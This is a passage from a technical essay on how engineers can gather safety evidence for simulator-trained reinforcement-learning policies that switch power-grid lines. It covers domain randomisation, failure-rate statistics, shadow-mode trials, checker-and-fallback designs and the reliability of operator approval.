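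This number does not apply to power grids. A game agent reacts many times a second and depends on precise timing, but a controller that adjusts set-points every five minutes can tolerate a delay of a few seconds. The home battery controller in HomeLabGym lost only 2 per cent of its reward when it moved from simulator to house. No measurement seems to have been published for topology control on a public grid. Getting one would require letting a simulator-trained policy act on the grid.

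### Randomising the simulator

Engineers who do not know the exact value of a parameter can vary it during training. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a set of parameters $\xi$, such as line impedances, breaker delays and the exponent $n$, from a distribution $p(\xi)$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all the versions:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi_\theta,\xi)\big],$$

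where $J$ is the total reward that policy $\pi_\theta$ earns in version $\xi$.

Varying the simulator's settings during training discourages the policy from relying on one exact value. If breaker delays range from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, a policy that sends two commands in quick succession will sometimes fail, so it learns to wait until the first breaker has moved. Ideally, the real grid then behaves like another version of the simulator.

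The range has to include the real value, though. Engineers who believed the relay limit at Landesbergen was 3,000 amperes might have varied it by 10 per cent, from 2,700 to 3,300, and the policy would never have been trained on a limit of 2,100. A range from 2,000 to 3,000 would have included it. But a policy that has no way to identify the actual limit would have to keep the current below 2,000 to be safe in every version, and would leave a third of the line's capacity unused if the limit was really 3,000.

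Averaging can also hide a danger even when the range of simulated versions includes it. If an action saves €10,000 in 95 per cent of versions and costs €100,000 in the other 5 per cent, its average gain is €4,500, so training reinforces it. If the real grid matches one of the bad versions, the action costs €100,000 every time it is used.

Parameters also tend to be wrong together. A simulator might give each of 100 solar plants a 5 per cent chance of disconnecting at too low a voltage. If it draws each plant's setting independently, about five plants disconnect early in a typical episode, and the chance of 20 or more is about one in ten million. But if the real plants share a manufacturer's faulty default setting, they may all disconnect at once. Wrong protection settings were common among Spanish plants in 2025.

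Finally, changing a simulator's parameters cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. For example, a steady-state simulator cannot produce the oscillations that preceded the Iberian blackout, whatever line impedances researchers use.

### Errors that all the sources share

Comparing several imperfect sources can reveal mistakes in each if the mistakes are independent. A log can show that a line carried more power than the simulator predicted, and a test rig can show that a relay is slower than its model.

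Much of the data, however, has a common origin. The simulator, the state estimator and the operator training simulator may all take line ratings and relay settings from the same database, and an engineer who sets up a relay in a rig will probably use the same values. All the sources may therefore agree only because they share the same wrong entry.

Training makes errors in the simulator more likely to matter. It searches for actions that score well, and an action can score well because the simulator is too optimistic about it. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount. On average, the action that scores best will look better than it is by more than three times the typical error. Diao and colleagues note that the models engineers use for planning and operation are also never perfect, and that they create security risks when they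 are too optimistic.

At Landesbergen, all the substitutes together could have missed the wrong relay limit. A simulator or a replay of recorded states would have used 3,000 amperes instead of the actual 2,100. E.ON Netz's logs could not have contradicted the higher figure if the current had never reached 2,100 amperes before. In a rig, a relay set to 3,000 would have worked correctly. Nothing in this data would have trained a controller to leave the coupler open, and the first sign of the error would have been the line tripping. Exploration on the live grid would have revealed the error the same way, but an engineer could have found it by reading the setting on the relay at Wehrendorf.

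## Where evidence of safety can come from

Suppose engineers have trained a policy in a good simulator and frozen it, and now want to let it switch lines on a transmission grid. They need evidence that it will not cause a blackout. Serious failures are so rare that the most direct test, running the policy and counting its failures, would take decades to produce a meaningful count.

### The rule of three

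Let $\lambda$ be the policy's true rate of serious failures per year. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would have given such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

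By the statistical rule of three, n years of operation without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/n per year. One year without a failure therefore rules out only rates above three failures a year. Showing that a policy fails less than once in ten years takes 30 years without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a hundred years takes 300. Any failure during that time lengthens the period required.

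| Rate to rule out | Years needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| One in 100 years | 300 | 474 | 630 |

One failure in a hundred years is not a strict standard, because if the failure is a $5 billion blackout, the expected cost is $50 million a year.

Operators of distribution grids can shorten the wait by pooling records, since 300 similar feeders collect 300 feeder-years in one year. Transmission grids differ too much from one another to pool their records, and each usually needs its own policy. A grid also changes too much over 30 years for its early records to count fully.

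The years may not be independent either. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that in some scenarios a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with some, presumably because repeating the same easy test many times would also produce a long run without failures. A decade of mild conditions on the grid could produce such a run too.

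### Why longer testing helps so little

The statistics of very reliable software have been familiar since the early 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ is

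$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After ten years without a failure, a policy has an even chance of running another ten without one, and a 25 per cent chance of running another 30. Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but that knowledge also needs evidence. For example, an engineer who wants a median of a million hours to failure, but is prepared to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before the test begins.

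Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the expected time to the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

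Their calculation gives shorter testing times for systems that act less often. Flight software handles about ten inputs a second. If it handled one an hour, and each test still took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 32 years. A topology controller that decides every five minutes makes only 31.5 million decisions in 300 years, and at 10 milliseconds each, one processor can simulate them in less than four days.

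A simulator can easily produce 300 years of operation without a failure. That result shows a low failure rate only in that simulator, under the weather, demand and faults that researchers chose to include. Engineers therefore need other tests to find where the simulator differs from the grid.

### Why a new version weakens the record

Butler and Finelli treat each repaired program as a new one with its own failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be running the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

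*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about assessing a system after a failure and a repair. They found that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to start again from zero. For example, if a policy fails in its 20th year and the target is one failure in a hundred years, starting again would require 300 more years without a failure, while keeping the record would require 454.

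An old version's clean record can count as evidence that a new version is safe, but it often adds little. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose first version has covered 69 million miles without a fatality. Although assessors are 80 per cent confident that the second version is safer, they need another 69 million miles to show, conservatively and with 95 per cent confidence, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that for machine learning, data from earlier versions is probably unusable because nobody can explain the models well enough.

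A policy that updated itself after every decision would have a record of only one decision per version. Even with just two releases a year, six months without a failure only rules out rates above six failures a year. Most of the evidence for each version therefore has to exist before it goes into service.

### Tests in simulation

A frozen policy that always takes its highest-rated action is a fixed function, so engineers can calculate what it would do in any state. They can take every five-minute snapshot from the past year, apply the policy's action in a simulator, and then remove each line in turn. For a grid with 200 lines, this takes 21 million power-flow calculations, or about 58 hours on one processor. Removing every pair of lines would take about eight months on one processor, or a few days on a hundred.

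If the policy's actions are simulated in last year's grid states and nothing overloads after the loss of any single line, the actions meet the N-1 criterion for line losses in those states, according to the model. The test does not cover states that did not occur last year, and it does not reveal errors in the model.

Published tests are far smaller. Malik tested controllers on 20 simulated episodes with forced line outages, and the best one survived them all. A controller that fails in 14 per cent of such episodes would still have a 5 per cent chance of surviving all 20. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) makes the same point about aircraft. Ten successes out of ten leave room for a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, and it takes 200 out of 200 to lower that limit to 1.5 per cent.

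Engineers can also search for failures. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, wrote a program that changes each input of a trained controller slightly, observes how the output responds, and keeps moving the inputs in the most harmful direction. Changing the readings of demand and renewable generation by at most 5 per cent made a voltage controller push the grid outside its safe range. They designed this as a cyberattack, but note that it can also represent the worst possible measurement error.

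Each failure found in this way is a definite weakness that engineers can examine. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because it does not sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur on the grid and so gives no failure rate.

A second simulator, built by a different team, can catch mistakes in the first, but Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that the two will fail independently. If each missed one dangerous action in 100, and the misses were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. In experiments with programs written by separate teams, the gain in reliability was much smaller than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. The two simulators will also both miss any danger that depends on an error in data they share. The second simulator is therefore most useful if it is dynamic and takes its settings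 directly from the relays.

Replaying past disturbances shows whether a policy would repeat known mistakes. Engineers could give it the state of the German grid at 22:10 on 4 November 2006 and see whether it closes the coupler at Landesbergen. They should run this test twice, once with the relay limit the dispatchers assumed and once with the real one. A policy that leaves the coupler open only when given the real limit depends on someone having entered that limit correctly. Large disturbances are rare, though, and passing the test proves little if the policy has already trained on them.

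### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy receives live data from the control centre, and its proposals go into a log instead of to the circuit breakers. It has to handle failed meters and late readings, probably for the first time. After a few months, engineers know how often it proposes an action, whether it responds in time, how often an N-1 check would have blocked it, and how often its proposals differ from the operators' decisions.

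When operators don't follow a policy's proposal, the grid's measurements can't show whether the proposal would have worked better. If the policy proposes splitting a substation and the operators redispatch power stations instead, the meters record only the effect of the redispatch. Operators' own logs also lack the result of the split.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a safety monitor in a car. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, this does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use a model to work out what would have happened without braking, and the answer may not be definitive. For a power grid, the model would be a simulator, so engineers would again be relying on the calculation they wanted to check.

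A longer trial does not solve this. If the policy disagrees with the operators on 2 per cent of decisions, independently each time, it will disagree about six times a day, and only one day in about 340 will have no disagreements. After the first disagreement, the policy, like Grid Mind's agent, responds to a grid shaped by the operators' actions, and the consequences of its own actions are never observed. When the policy agrees with the operators, the result is evidence, but only about actions they would have taken anyway.

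A log of the policy's proposals is more useful if it also records the policy's version and inputs, the operators' action and what happened next. Salako and Muhammad found that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious. A grid log should at least separate unnecessary actions from missed ones.

### Advice and limited authority

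Once operators can accept the policy's proposals, they can measure how the grid responds to the ones they accept. These measurements are the first direct evidence about actions the operators might not have thought of themselves. The sample is biased, because operators accept proposals that look safe to them. Good results from accepted proposals therefore provide little evidence about the rejected ones, or about how the policy would perform without operators.

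The policy could then act by itself within narrow limits. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) select a small set of busbar arrangements in advance for different wind and demand conditions, which avoids the risks of real-time switching decisions. They use optimisation, but a learned policy could choose from the same kind of list. Ten arrangements allow only 90 changes from one to another, few enough to simulate each in detail.

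Salako and Muhammad describe Doer/Checker/Fallback, a common structure for self-driving cars that would also suit a grid. The policy proposes an action, a separate program checks it, and a simpler controller takes over if the action fails the check. On a grid, the fallback might leave the topology alone and alert an operator. Malik's forced outages show that this is not always enough, so the fallback may also need its own rules for redispatch or load shedding. Staff can test the handover by deliberately cutting the policy's data link at a quiet hour.

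This structure also reduces the evidence needed, at least in principle. A failure now requires a dangerous proposal and a mistake by the checker, so

$$\lambda_{\text{failure}} = \lambda_{\text{proposal}} \times q,$$

where $\lambda_{\text{proposal}}$ is the yearly rate of dangerous proposals and $q$ is the share of them that the checker lets through. To stay below one failure in a hundred years, it is enough that the policy makes less than one dangerous proposal a year and the checker misses fewer than one in 100. By the rule of three, three years in shadow mode without a dangerous proposal would support the first claim, and 300 dangerous test proposals, all blocked, would support the second. Without the checker, engineers would need 300 clean years.

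Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest designing systems so that nobody has to depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance against ever assuming that a safety program fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Three years and 300 tests are a best case, because the checker may share the training simulator's errors. If it does, it will let through the dangerous actions that those errors hide, like the action filters used in safe exploration, and engineers reading the shadow-mode log may not recognise them either. The 300 test proposals therefore have to include cases where the checker's data are wrong, such as an outdated relay setting or a stuck breaker.

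### Monitoring and review

Evidence keeps accumulating after release. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, suggest releasing a system once there is a reasonable, evidence-based expectation that it will meet its safety target, then using operating data to strengthen that expectation. They add that this requires a robust safety culture in the organisation. On a grid, the approach works better if the policy starts with little authority, so that it can do only limited damage if the expectation is wrong.

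Monitoring has to cover the grid as well as the policy, because the assumptions behind a trained model can stop holding. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) give an example from PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Pandemic restrictions cut its weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4 per cent between March and May 2020. They also found that when a model's performance declines gradually, it is hard to tell when staff should switch to a backup or retrain the model. For a grid policy, engineers could set that point in advance, for example by handing control to the fallback whenever demand or flows leave the range covered in training.

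After each disturbance, staff need to establish what the policy received, what it proposed and what the checker did. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without that information, a utility cannot tell whether to correct the policy, the checker or the data.

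### Frozen versions and approved batches

All this evidence applies to only one version of the policy. If the policy kept learning in service, its test results would soon be out of date, and a reviewer investigating a disturbance might be unable to recreate the version that caused it.

Engineers can still improve a frozen policy in batches, by releasing new versions. Version 1 stays in service while they collect records of disturbances, wrong predictions and rejected advice. They correct the simulator, retrain the policy in it and freeze the result as version 2. Version 2 then goes through the simulation tests, a few weeks in shadow mode and a trial as an adviser, with version 1 ready to take over again. One or two releases a year would leave time for the four-month review in PRC-012-2.

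Engineers can save some work by running both versions of the controller on a year of stored snapshots and listing the states where their actions differ. If they differ in 1 per cent of the 105,120 snapshots, staff have about 1,050 cases to study in a detailed simulator. This partly answers the pessimism about old data in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, because the same switching action in the same state has the same immediate effect, whichever version chose it. The comparison does not cover states outside the archive, and one changed action in the morning can put the grid in a different state by the afternoon.

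*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested staged upgrades on robot-like agents in simulation. New versions had to pass compatibility checks and a shadow period, after which they were monitored and could be rolled back. Over 15 runs, no unsafe version went into service, and the rate of unsafe activations was 60 percentage points lower than with unchecked upgrades. The agents' final success rate was 67.4 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent for unchecked upgrades and 65.5 per cent for no upgrades. On these figures, the checks removed about three quarters of the improvement, although the difference between checked and unchecked upgrades may be due to chance.

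Updating the policy in batches also makes it slow to correct. A weakness discovered in January might remain until the summer release. Engineers can often remove the dangerous action from the permitted list without waiting for that release, once they have checked that the policy still has a safe alternative in the states where it used that action.

### What control rooms used in 2025 and 2026

Grid operators have mostly stayed at the advisory stage. In August 2025 ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast how much energy the batteries on its grid would hold and how much power large flexible customers would draw, up to a week ahead. It was also developing a tool to find market prices distorted by bad input data. It listed faster real-time optimisation and recommendations during emergencies only as potential uses.

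PJM had tried machine learning for two tasks closer to the equipment. One program used outage tickets to predict when new equipment would be energised. PJM found it too complex to put into production and left the decision to people. Another method produced load-shedding plans and passed its tests, but staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it out. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) reports that PJM was still discussing how to apply AI to its work in October 2026, when it held its first summit on the subject.

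TenneT's GridOptions tool suggests topology switching measures to its staff. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple measures could reduce congestion on lines by 10 to 20 per cent. The tool covered eight substations and was so slow that TenneT could use it only for the following day. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a faster demonstration assistant that proposes topology actions in less than a second, with an N-1 check, and leaves the decision to the operator.

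Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI that would support operators in real time. No grid operator has publicly reported letting a learned policy switch transmission lines without a person's approval. The devices that do act alone, such as relays and governors, follow rules that engineers wrote.

### Whether human approval is a real check

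Nearly all current use is advisory, so safety depends on operators rejecting bad advice. Critics object that approval becomes a formality under time pressure. A policy that made a proposal every five minutes would make 144 in a 12-hour shift. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, an operator who approved everything would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and careful reading would matter only about once in seven shifts.

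Few studies have directly measured how operators treat a learned policy's advice, but past emergencies support the objection that they may not check it. In 2006, E.ON Netz's staff closed the coupler at Landesbergen about two minutes after RWE's call, without running a load-flow calculation. Staff who skip that calculation for their own idea in an emergency would probably skip it for a program's recommendation too.

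PJM developed its load-shedding method after a storm in 2022 left it with 16 transmission outages and several constraints to relieve at once. According to Walter and colleagues, PJM's tools and procedures were designed for one contingency and one constraint at a time. An operator would therefore have had no standard way to verify a program's plan that day.

*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, raises a version of the problem that develops more slowly. It reports a survey of 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, and describes tools that support human decisions. It also repeats a warning from finance that, as these methods spread, people who oversee fewer decisions may understand less about their effects. The concern is plausible, but it does not come from measurements in control rooms.

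The objection is right about decisions that must be made within seconds or a few minutes. It is much weaker for advice like GridOptions provides, because staff have hours to run their own calculations for the next day. For decisions in between, the design of the tool matters. The control system should do nothing if the operator does not respond, and the screen should show N-1 results from a separate program for both the proposed action and no action.

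Operators can also measure how reliably their staff catch bad proposals. In a training simulator, instructors can mix known bad proposals into the policy's advice at the pace of a real emergency. If staff reject all of 60 bad proposals, their miss rate is probably below 5 per cent. If they approve 12 of the 60, $q$ in the earlier formula is about 0.2 for the human check. The check would then make dangerous actions about five times rarer, and a safety case should not assume a larger reduction.
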